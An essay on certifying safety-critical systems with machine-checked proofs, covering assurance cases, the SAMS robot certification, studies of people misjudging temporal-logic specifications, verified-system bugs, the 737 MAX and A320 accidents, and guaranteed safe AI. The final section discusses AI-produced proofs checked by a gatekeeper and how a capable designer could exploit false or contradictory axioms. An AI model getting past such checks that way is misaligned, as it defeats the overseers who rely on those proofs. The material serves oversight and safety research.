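Machine-checked proof can narrow what certifiers have to judge. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, divides doubts about a system's safety into *logic doubt*, about whether the conclusion follows from what people know, and *epistemic doubt*, about whether their knowledge of the system and its surroundings is accurate and complete. A prover can remove nearly all logic doubt. Epistemic doubt remains in the premises and in the interpretation of the conclusion, and people need evidence, experience and review to reduce it.

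As an illustration, Rushby uses a formally correct proof that God exists, checked with the prover PVS. Most readers of such a proof will want to know what it assumes and what "God" means in its conclusion, and won't spend much time on its steps.

He suggests putting the whole argument for a system's safety into a prover, including the steps that rest on judgement. Those steps would use a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. The prover can't assess those reasons, but evaluators could remove an assumption and see which conclusions no longer follow. For example, if they deleted "the obstacle does not move" from the robot's axioms, the proof of "no collision" would fail.

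Rushby also recommends stating premises as simple limits. A detailed simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact deceleration in given circumstances, which is more than the safety argument needs. It gives the maximum stopping distance only indirectly. Doubts about the limit should be easier to settle than doubts about all the equations. For example, an assessor with a tape measure can test whether a robot stops within 0.7 m from 2 m/s.

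People can also reduce epistemic doubt by assuming less. Rushby's talk *Logic and Epistemology* (2013) gives the example of a design that tolerates components failing in any way. Its designers need no evidence about how those components fail, but the design is more complicated, so there is more logic to get right. This is often worthwhile if a prover checks the logic, although assuming less can reduce performance, as it does when designers assume that a robot always brakes as it would on a wet floor.

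Rushby says that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft up to 2013 originated in faulty requirements for the wider system, or in a mismatch between those requirements and the software's. If so, premises deserve most of the certifiers' attention. He suspects that showing the premises are complete, for instance that nobody has overlooked a hazard, will be much harder than showing that the stated ones are true.

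### A braking axiom inside an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. It usually has the shape of a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose stricter rules for building one:

- The narrower claims should guarantee the claim above them wherever possible. If this takes an extra assumption, the authors state it as a *side claim* and support it too.
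- Evidence has to distinguish between a claim and its negation.
- The authors have to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the argument. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.
- The authors may leave some doubts unresolved, but only if they have examined them and consciously accepted them.

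For the robot, the main claim could be that it never hits a stationary obstacle in a certain warehouse. The proof links this claim to the axioms, and each axiom then needs its own support. The part of the case for the braking axiom might look like this, with invented test results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With any load up to 100 kg, the robot brakes at 4 m/s² or more wherever it drives |
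| Evidence | 60 hard stops on three types of floor, with new and worn tyres, empty and fully loaded, the weakest at 4.6 m/s² |
| Side claim | Only floor, tyres and load noticeably affect braking |
| Undercutting defeater | All 60 stops were on dry floors |
| Rebutting defeater | A later stop on a mopped floor reached only 2 m/s² |
| Response | Limit the claim to dry floors, and keep the robot off while a floor is wet |
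| Residual doubt | Somebody may spill water and not report it |
| Limits of use | This warehouse, dry floors, loads up to 100 kg, tyres no more worn than those in the trials |

The response defends the claim about the brakes by adding the claim that the cleaners will always switch the robot off before they mop. That claim also needs evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under these rules a claim counts as unsupported until somebody has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Every claim above it also counts as unsupported until then. An open question about mopping would therefore leave the main claim unsupported, however good the proof is.

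To weigh evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the probability p of seeing it if the claim is true with the probability q of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure they discuss is (p − q)/(p + q). Suppose the claim is that a robot brakes well even on worn tyres. Trials with new tyres would probably go well whether or not the claim is true, so p and q might both be 0.95, and the measure is 0. Trials with worn tyres might have p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, which gives 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating such figures in most cases, but they think it helps to ask informally how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true. By this test, driving the robot across the wet floor is better evidence for its axioms than rereading the proof, which would look the same whether or not the axioms were true.

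The wording of the evidence also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if people ignore its failures. "The robot passed 60 braking tests" is therefore weak evidence unless the report also states that the tests were consecutive and that no others failed.

A long list of axioms is also a problem, because small doubts about each one can add up to a lot of doubt. If there are 20 independent axioms and the certifiers are 95 per cent sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is only about 36 per cent. If they are 99 per cent sure of each, it is about 82 per cent. The robot may still be safe if an axiom is false, as it is when the brakes slow it at 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, so these figures are lower bounds on the probability that it is safe.

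There is no generally accepted way to calculate overall confidence in a case. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway's review of twelve proposed methods, all of which could produce implausible results. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express this confidence. In practice, people often deal with the doubts until they judge the remaining confidence "adequate", according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

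### The SAMS certification

A German research project called SAMS took a robot's collision-avoidance software through certification with the help of a theorem prover. Existing products used a laser scanner with a few preset safety zones and stopped the vehicle when something entered the current zone. Each zone had to cover many speeds, so it was too large for most of them. Walter, Täubig and Lüth, in *Experiences in Applying Formal Verification in Robotics*, describe software that calculates a new zone as the robot moves:

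1. It takes a range of speeds and turning rates that is sure to include the true ones.
2. From measured braking distances, it works out how far and along what curve the robot could travel before it stops.
3. It calculates an area that contains every part of the robot throughout that movement, with a margin for approximation errors.
4. If the scanner detects an obstacle in that area, the robot has to stop.

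The team used Isabelle to prove that the calculated area is always large enough. They first had to describe the robot's world in Isabelle, including outlines, obstacles, arcs and braking. This took eleven files with about 110 definitions and 510 lemmas and theorems. A researcher with a good mathematical background but no experience of Isabelle wrote them in about five months. The team then attached a formal specification to each important function in the C program and proved that the code met it.

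The guarantee depends on several domain axioms: the steering stays fixed while the robot brakes, obstacles stand still, and braking distances measured on a straight line carry over to curves by an argument about energy. It also assumes that the brakes work equally well at all times and in all places, which is false if the floor has a wet patch. A zone calculated from braking distances measured on a dry floor could be too short on a wet one, even if the software is correct.

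#### What the assessors had to read

The assessors came from TÜV Süd, a German certification body. *The Importance of Being Formal* (Frese, Hausmann and colleagues, 2009) describes the team's plan for Isabelle to check the proofs so that the reviewers could concentrate on whether the specifications expressed the right safety properties and whether the assumptions held. For example, the braking axiom for a simplified robot is that if the software signals a stop, the reaction time has passed and the robot is still moving, then it is slowing down by at least a specified amount. A reviewer can understand and question this axiom without knowing how to follow an Isabelle proof.

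The team made the definitions easy to review by keeping them close to textbook mathematics. For example, one function determines whether a point is inside an outline by checking that the point lies to the left of every edge, going anticlockwise. If the team had also used this test as the definition of "inside", the code would have matched its specification automatically. But the test works only for outlines without dents. For an L-shaped robot, it counts only the corner of the L as inside, so the software would protect a much smaller robot than the real one, and the proof would not reveal the error.

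Frese and colleagues therefore defined the inside as the outline together with every region it encloses, a definition that a non-programmer can check. Proving the code correct against this definition takes much more work, but the proof fails unless the specification rules out dents. The team also found a condition it had actually missed. If the outline has only two corners, the code accepts every point on the infinite line through them, which could be dangerous if the outline marks free space.

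In 2009 the team expected most certification bodies to be unfamiliar with formal proof. Walter and colleagues later wrote that, to their surprise, the assessors were quite open to it. The team used Isabelle, but they thought another well-known prover with good documentation, an active research community and enough hours of use would also have been acceptable. They estimated that people had used Isabelle seriously for about two million hours. Engineers also cite long use to justify relying on uncertified compilers. Such use is some evidence that Isabelle is reliable, but it doesn't support the assumptions people enter into it.

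TÜV Süd certified that the algorithm and code met the SIL 3 requirements of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard. It also confirmed that the verification tools complied.

#### What the team found hard

Rearranging a few statements in the program could break a proof even if the program's behaviour didn't change, and somebody then had to repair the proof by hand. Isabelle also gave less automatic help with real-number arithmetic than the team had hoped. In 2009 the team didn't consider formalisation on this scale commercially viable, although other projects could reuse the results.

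It was tempting to write specifications that merely restated the code, and easy to write correct ones that nobody could prove. A specification could also be safe but useless, for example if it gave the robot a safety zone too large to fit through a door. The team tested for this in practice and in simulations. At first, the robot had to make an emergency stop whenever it exceeded the highest speed at which anyone had measured its braking distance. This happened too often, so the team estimated the distance at higher speeds. Their quadratic estimate looked reasonable, but they needed a cubic one to complete the proof.

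The model also treats the computer's limited-precision numbers as exact, which in rare cases could hide a run-time error. It leaves out execution time and hardware faults. The certification focused on software, and Frese and colleagues assumed that engineers could handle hardware faults by standard methods.

SAMS is a good precedent for certifying specifications and code, but only a partial one for certifying domain axioms. Its guarantee holds if the robot meets the assumptions and its settings are correct or cautious. Whoever installs the software still has to measure the braking distances and check whether the floor is the same everywhere.

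### What standards and laws require

Guidance for aircraft software is particularly explicit about the assumptions behind proofs. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, supplements the main guidance for such software. According to NASA, it lets developers use formal methods as evidence without first having to justify them as an alternative to the usual methods. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, set out the main conditions in 2010, while the supplement was still in draft:

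- The notation has an exact mathematical meaning.
- The developers justify the claim that the method is sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- They describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, for example about the computer or the range of the data.

If developers translate a requirement into formal notation, a review or analysis also has to show that the formal version is at least as strict as the original. Proof can replace some tests, but tests of the final program are still required. Brown and colleagues add that developers can prove every requirement on their list and still have forgotten one.

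DO-333 covers software, but developers usually introduce a braking figure at the level of the whole aircraft or system. ARP4754A, the aviation guideline for that level, calls for somebody independent to validate each assumption, according to *How to Manage Assumptions in Aircraft System Development*, a guide by the consultancy DMD Solutions. The developers then record the evidence and mark the assumption as closed.

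IEC 61508-3 focuses more on the development process. Developers have to trace each safety requirement to the code and test the result against that requirement, and the standard lists measures they should consider. Walter and colleagues report that their tools covered four of the six measures for design and development, as well as formal proof and static analysis, which examines code without running it. As a result, they didn't have to run functional tests on the verified parts of the program. These measures don't establish how well a wheel grips a floor.

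The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Frese and colleagues noted in 2009 that it emphasised hardware such as cages and light curtains. The 2025 edition states more of its requirements for safety-related control functions explicitly. The standard has two parts, one for the robot's manufacturer and one for those who build the robot into a workplace. This division suits domain axioms, because a manufacturer can test the brakes but usually doesn't know what floor the robot will run on.

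#### The EU Machinery Regulation

As of December 2026, the EU's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, an event page from the Swedish research institute RISE. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, says the regulation is meant to cover autonomous mobile machines better, as well as AI that ensures safety functions.

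The regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery, which the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises. One category is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It isn't obvious whether this includes a system that stops learning before it is sold. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the phrase as covering behaviour learned in training as well as in use. On that reading, a neural network that judges from camera images whether a floor is wet, and limits the robot's speed accordingly, would need outside assessment even if it never changed after training. A fixed calculation like the one in SAMS would not fall into this category.

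The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", came into force in July 2026. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now be part of the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object on behalf of European trade unions that machines have no equivalent AI-specific rules in the meantime. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but a standard can't create a legal duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that only one of these harmonised standards, on quality management, had come out. However, its timeline shows that the AI Act's rules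 for high-risk AI in other regulated products won't apply until 2 August 2028 either. The change may therefore do workers little harm if the Commission meets its deadline and carries the requirements over in full.

### What a usable sign-off contains

A signature under "the robot is safe" is almost useless, because nobody can tell later what the signatory had checked. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends stating what the system can do, under which conditions, on what evidence and assumptions, and which changes call for new restrictions or a new assessment. For the braking axiom, a sign-off could look like this:

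| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Named assumption | Within 0.1 s of a stop command, the robot starts to brake at 4 m/s² or more |
| Version | Robot model, software release and type of tyre |
| Operating conditions | One named warehouse, dry floors, up to 2 m/s and 100 kg |
| Evidence | The report on the 60 stops, the instrument's calibration, and a check that cleaners switch the robot off |
| Accepted doubts | Spills that nobody reports |
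| Signatories | The manufacturer's safety engineer for the brakes, and the site manager for the floor and cleaning |
| Expiry | After twelve months or 1,000 hours of driving, whichever comes first |
| Triggers for review | A hard stop below 4.4 m/s², new tyres, software or floor coating, a change of cleaning routine, or any collision |

Two people sign because neither knows enough to certify the axiom alone. The manufacturer's engineer can sign that the robot brakes at 4 m/s² or more on any floor where the coefficient of friction is at least 0.45. The site manager can sign that the floor meets that minimum whenever the robot runs. Together these statements imply the axiom that the robot brakes at 4 m/s² or more at that site, and a prover can check that they do. If the robot later slips, investigators will know which statement to examine.

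The expiry date covers gradual changes such as tyre wear, and the triggers cover sudden ones. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume the product and the evidence are fairly stable. For AI systems that act on their own, it recommends also tracking changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that invalidate the argument. The same practice would suit a robot that receives software updates every month.

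In this example, a runtime monitor could report any hard stop below 4.4 m/s². That threshold is above the certified 4 m/s² so that people can investigate while the axiom is still true. But the report helps only if somebody has the job of reading it and the authority to take the robot out of service. The sign-off should also name that person and state how fast the robot may drive until they reply.

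## How well do people judge axioms and specifications?

A sign-off on a braking figure is little use if the signers can't tell a good assumption from a bad one. In experiments, people have judged much simpler specifications poorly and tended to approve ones they should have rejected. The participants were mostly amateurs playing games, but professionals have also approved assumptions that later failed, sometimes fatally.

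### Approving a specification that allows failure

Many robotics researchers claim that people can check a robot by reading a formal specification of its behaviour. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how things change over time. None of the 25 papers had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

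Siu and colleagues ran such a test with signal temporal logic, or STL, which can express numbers and time limits. For example,

G[0,30] (d > 1)

means that the distance d is greater than 1 at every moment from 0 to 30. With F in place of G, d has to exceed 1 only at some moment in that period.

The 62 participants judged positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for blue's plans, and chose one of three answers:

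- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- Some plan that meets it loses.
- No plan can meet it.

Participants judged 45 per cent of the specifications correctly on average. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it could have expected to get about 50 per cent right.

Participants usually recognised a valid specification, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one. Suppose a specification requires only that blue bring the flag home within 30 steps. A plan that goes round the red player meets the specification and wins, but a plan that runs straight into the red player on the way also meets it and loses, so finding the first plan doesn't justify approving the specification.

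Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better. However, the 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Siu and colleagues don't apply their 45 per cent figure to real certification. Their participants were new to the task and lost nothing by approving a bad specification, whereas a professional assessor can spend months on a case and ask for tests. But the specifications had at most 49 symbols each, which made them far simpler than those for most real robots.

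Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them produce examples. They used a simpler game and allowed only two answers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Two of the three groups had to draw one losing route that met the specification before they could reject it, or three winning routes before they could approve it. In one of these groups, a program also checked that the routes met the specification.

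| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% |
| Examples, unchecked | 66% |
| Examples, checked by a program | 67% |

The differences weren't significant, but the comparison included only 45 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The exercise also made it easier to prove a specification invalid than valid, because one losing route is enough to prove it invalid, while three winning routes don't prove it valid.

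### Misreading "always" and "until"

Some errors come from the specification language itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), but no numerical time limits. They asked students on a logic course and researchers with experience of LTL to translate short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas.

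| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, a year later | 24% | 47% |

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out "always". For a robot, the requirement might be G(close → stopped), meaning that whenever a person is close, the robot is stopped. Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment. If nobody is close at that moment, the formula is true even if the robot later drives into someone.

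People also misread "until" (U). The formula "stopped U clear" means that the robot stays stopped until the area is clear, and that the area eventually becomes clear. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the later eleven, missed the second part when translating such formulas. An engineer who made the same mistake while writing domain axioms could unknowingly assume that people always get out of the way.

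Experts make mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues describe one common wrong answer, G(Red) U (not Red), as unsatisfiable, meaning nothing could make it true. But under the usual definition of "until", it is true whenever the red light is off at the start, because then there is no earlier moment at which G(Red) has to hold.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

People who write machine-checked proofs for a living also rely on assumptions that turn out to be false. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that hold copies of the same data and have to stay in step when messages go astray or, in some cases, when a machine crashes. They found 16 bugs:

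- Eleven were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in specifications.

Most of the eleven came from a mismatch between what the verified code assumed and what the layer provided. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when a read returned only part of one. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Its developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network has the stated properties. That is true, but the guarantee doesn't apply when the network lacks those properties, just as the robot's theorem about stopping doesn't apply on a wet floor.

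The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which reported success if the prover crashed, even for a program that asserted a falsehood.

One of the specification bugs was a test in Chapar that could not fail. It was meant to check that anyone who saw a post about a photo could also see the photo, but it only checked a second time that the post wasn't empty. The other bug was that IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. The software did this anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove the protection, it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and didn't count it as a bug.

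In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement. A single year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. This suggests that the proofs prevented such bugs, though the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list post, objected that the verified systems should in fairness be compared with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost.

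The study is a good guide to where robot certifiers should look. The corresponding places are the code that turns sensor signals into positions and the code that turns a stop command into brake pressure. But the study covered only three prototypes, none of them robots, so it doesn't show that eleven out of sixteen robot failures will start there. Networks are also easier to test than floors, because nobody has a complete list of what a floor or a pedestrian may do. Network documentation warns that messages may arrive twice or not at all, and a program can deliberately cause both.

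### How pilots were expected to respond

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it immediately with the ordinary controls, and follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the stabiliser's motor.

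Boeing seemed to have good reasons for this. The assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models. Pilots had also tested the hazard in a simulator. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

But the simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating any fault that could cause the movement. A faulty sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The tests were therefore weak evidence for the assumption that mattered, that pilots could cope with all these warnings at once.

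On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully towards the end, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Flight data suggest that this crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The motor was apparently on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

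The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the motor, and the plane landed safely. That crew eventually responded as Boeing had assumed pilots would. Anyone who judged the assumption by that flight alone would have approved it, much as participants in the flag game may have approved a specification after finding one winning plan.

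The FAA had approved the assessment. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt spoke of "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The weakness in the method was already apparent in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no way to estimate how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

### How an aircraft was expected to land

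The braking logic of the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 depended on two assumptions:

1. If both main landing gears carry enough weight, or the wheels on both are turning fast enough, the aircraft is on the ground.
2. If the aircraft is on the ground, at least one of these signals will soon follow.

The first protects against accidents like the one in 1991, when a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 and all 223 people on board died. The second is true of ordinary landings, because the weight settles onto the wheels and the runway spins them up. Either signal was enough to release the wing spoilers, so the logic even seemed to allow for one of them failing.

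At Warsaw, only the first assumption held. A single storm interfered with both signals. The crew approached fast because of reported wind shear, as the airline's manual allowed. They also banked against the crosswind, so one gear touched down well before the other. The speed and the bank delayed the weight signal, and water on the runway delayed the wheel-speed signal. The crew could not override the logic to release the spoilers or reversers.

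A reviewer who considered each signal separately could easily have approved the second assumption. The flaw shows up only if the reviewer asks what could disable both signals together.

Even after the accident, people disagreed about how much the design mattered. The official report's conclusions attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, with the braking logic as a further influence. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) analysed the causes described in the report and argued that its conclusions left out some fundamental ones.

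### The dispute over proving programs correct

Critics had long warned that a proof couldn't rule out failures like these. In his 1985 essay *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described how an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising Moon. Smith argued that every program works with a simplified model of the world. A proof of correctness shows that the program matches a specification, which also relies on such a model, but it doesn't show that the model matches the world. Smith therefore thought "relative consistency" would be a better name than "correctness".

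The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but not about a program running on a physical machine. The machine's behaviour depends on causes such as heat and faulty wiring, which people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that general program verification was impossible even in theory.

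Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. They said he had misrepresented their field, since people who verify programs know that they are reasoning about models. Others pointed out that engineers also use a model of a bridge to calculate whether it will stand, and that nobody calls this pointless.

Fetzer was right that no proof covers the physical machine without further assumptions, and his critics mostly agreed. The absence of protocol bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar suggests that proof is still useful. A more practical worry is that customers who hear "proved correct" may overlook the assumptions behind the proof.

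In the 1980s, a British defence laboratory designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where failure could kill. Its promoters advertised its design as proven. The designers had described the chip at several levels, from a short specification down to the circuits, and a complete proof would have linked each level to the next. Avra Cohn at Cambridge used the HOL prover to verify the top link and part of the one below, but the designers had checked the lowest link only by simulation. Cohn warned that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip or its designers' intentions, only about descriptions of them.

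Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to sell VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 for exaggerating what had been proved. The company went out of business before a court could decide the case. A review for NASA also found that the chip had not been fully formally verified. The dispute was about which steps had been proved, not about a false axiom. Charter would have seen the gaps before it paid if it had been given a list of the proved and unproved steps.

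### Which remedies would have helped?

Engineers have several ways to catch mistakes in specifications and assumptions. The flag game experiments tested only two of them on people, plain language and making examples, and neither produced a significant gain. Other methods have exposed real faults, but those results didn't come from comparing reviewers who used the methods with reviewers who didn't.

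**Plain language** also did little to expose the faulty assumptions behind the 737 MAX. Boeing stated them in English that any pilot could understand, and the FAA accepted them. Translating plain language into formal notation may help the person who does it. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin turned the crew manual's description of the brakes into formal diagrams, which helped to identify ambiguities and gaps. A plain-language version is still worth having because people who can't read formulas need it to raise objections.

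A simulation can expose a false assumption only if it includes the circumstances that make the assumption false. Boeing's tests would have been more informative if they had started with a faulty sensor and simulated the alerts that followed. For the A320, a simulated landing on one gear, at high speed and on a flooded runway, could have revealed the delay, but somebody would have had to think of that combination first.

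**Checks for vacuous truth** look for requirements that a system meets trivially. A tool could report that Chapar's test can't fail, or that "close → stopped" is true of every run in which nobody is close at the start. A related check tests whether a set of requirements can be met at all. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes an automatic way to do this for STL. It also notes that language models can help translate requirements into temporal logic, but make mistakes and need accurate human supervision. Neither check will catch every error. G(Red) U (not Red) passes the second check unless the engineer adds the condition that the light is on at the start. Boeing's assumptions about pilots would probably have passed both checks, since they were neither trivial nor contradictory.

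**Deriving unwelcome consequences** exposed a problem in IronFleet's specification. Fonseca and colleagues combined it with the specification of a simple counter and proved that a single "add one" operation could leave the counter at any value, which few people who had approved the specification would have accepted. They also wrote a tool that disables random parts of a program and checks whether it still passes verification. For the three functions they tried, the average number of attempts needed to remove IronFleet's protection against repeated requests and still pass verification ranged from 18 to 8,015.

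The same approach would have suited the A320. An engineer can derive from the braking logic that if one landing gear carries too little weight and its wheels turn too slowly, the spoilers stay shut no matter how long the aircraft has been on the runway. A reviewer who read that would probably ask whether it could happen.

Fonseca and colleagues put these methods and others into a testing toolkit that detects 13 of their 16 bugs. They built it after finding the bugs, so it may detect a smaller share of new ones. It also misses Chapar's test that can't fail.

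**Independent reviewers** can find bugs that developers miss, as Fonseca and colleagues did. But reviewers from different organisations can still miss the same flaw. For example, the FAA reviewed assumptions that Boeing had based on the FAA's own guidance. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is about 22 per cent. If they all stop after finding one plan that works, it is closer to 60 per cent. It may be better to give reviewers different jobs, such as paying one only to find a case where the assumption fails.

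Another option is to ask people about a system's behavior, which is easier to judge than a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts from the view that non-experts can't be expected to judge whether a formula captures exactly what they want. In its method, they classify individual runs of a system as acceptable or not, and give hints in ordinary language. For example, to decide between "close → stopped" and G(close → stopped), a tool could show a run in which a person steps in front of the robot after a few seconds and the robot keeps going. The first formula allows that run and the second forbids it, so if the user rejects the run, the tool can pick the second formula and the user doesn't need to read either one.

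Some indirect evidence supports this. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data and found that Greenman's participants were better at judging whether one run met a formula than Siu's participants had been at judging all possible runs. But Greenman's participants had training in LTL and only two answers to choose from. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses a similar method to choose between candidate translations of English statements, but the method applied in only a few cases, and the paper calls for a larger study.

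The method also depends on what the runs contain. If a tool had shown pilots only simulated MCAS failures with a moving stabiliser and no other warnings, the pilots could have classified every run correctly and still approved the assumption.

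## Does human certification still work for systems more capable than their certifiers?

People can check a proof that they could never have found. Finding a proof may take great skill because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking a finished one is mechanical. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker for the Metamath language that has only 300 lines of code. The checker runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, no matter who or what found the proof.

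Somebody has to check a proof's axioms against the world, however clever the machine that wrote the proof. Suppose a machine far cleverer than any engineer designs a robot and supplies a million-line proof that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. A small program can check the proof, but one line of it assumes that the coefficient of friction between tyres and floor is always at least 0.45. To check that assumption, somebody has to measure the floor.

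A more capable designer can make a false axiom more dangerous. A Gödel machine, for example, would do this if it used up the robot's safety margin. Contradictory axioms would be worse, since a strong prover could find the contradiction and then "prove" any design safe. Tegmark and Omohundro write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, but this is true only if the axioms are true and the checker has no bug like the one in Lean's kernel.

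But a capable designer can also make the certifiers' work easier. If it finds a design that stays safe with braking of only 2 m/s², the certifiers no longer have to justify assuming 4 m/s².

### Provably safe and guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. Producing it takes four steps:

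1. Discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

They expect AI to do most of the work, but they want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. Hardware would then enforce the result. Graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a valid proof. They compare this to drug approval, where society agrees on the standards, but enforcement here would be automatic.

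Some specifications are much easier to write than others. Tegmark and Omohundro set aside "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with computer security, where they think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even that specification would let in a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

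- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which provides a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

These parts fit Michael Jackson's account of requirements. The world model is his E (the environment), the safety specification is his R (the requirements), and the certificate shows that R follows from E and a description of the system. For the robot, the certificate could be a proof that its distance to an obstacle always exceeds its braking distance, v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration. A program can check the proof, but the value of b is still an assumption about the brakes.

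The framework makes such assumptions easier to find by putting them in the world model, but people may not always write that model themselves. According to *Funded projects*, a page from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), teams of humans will write world models, specifications and certificates at first, and AI systems will do so later.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched to put these ideas into practice. The original aim was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

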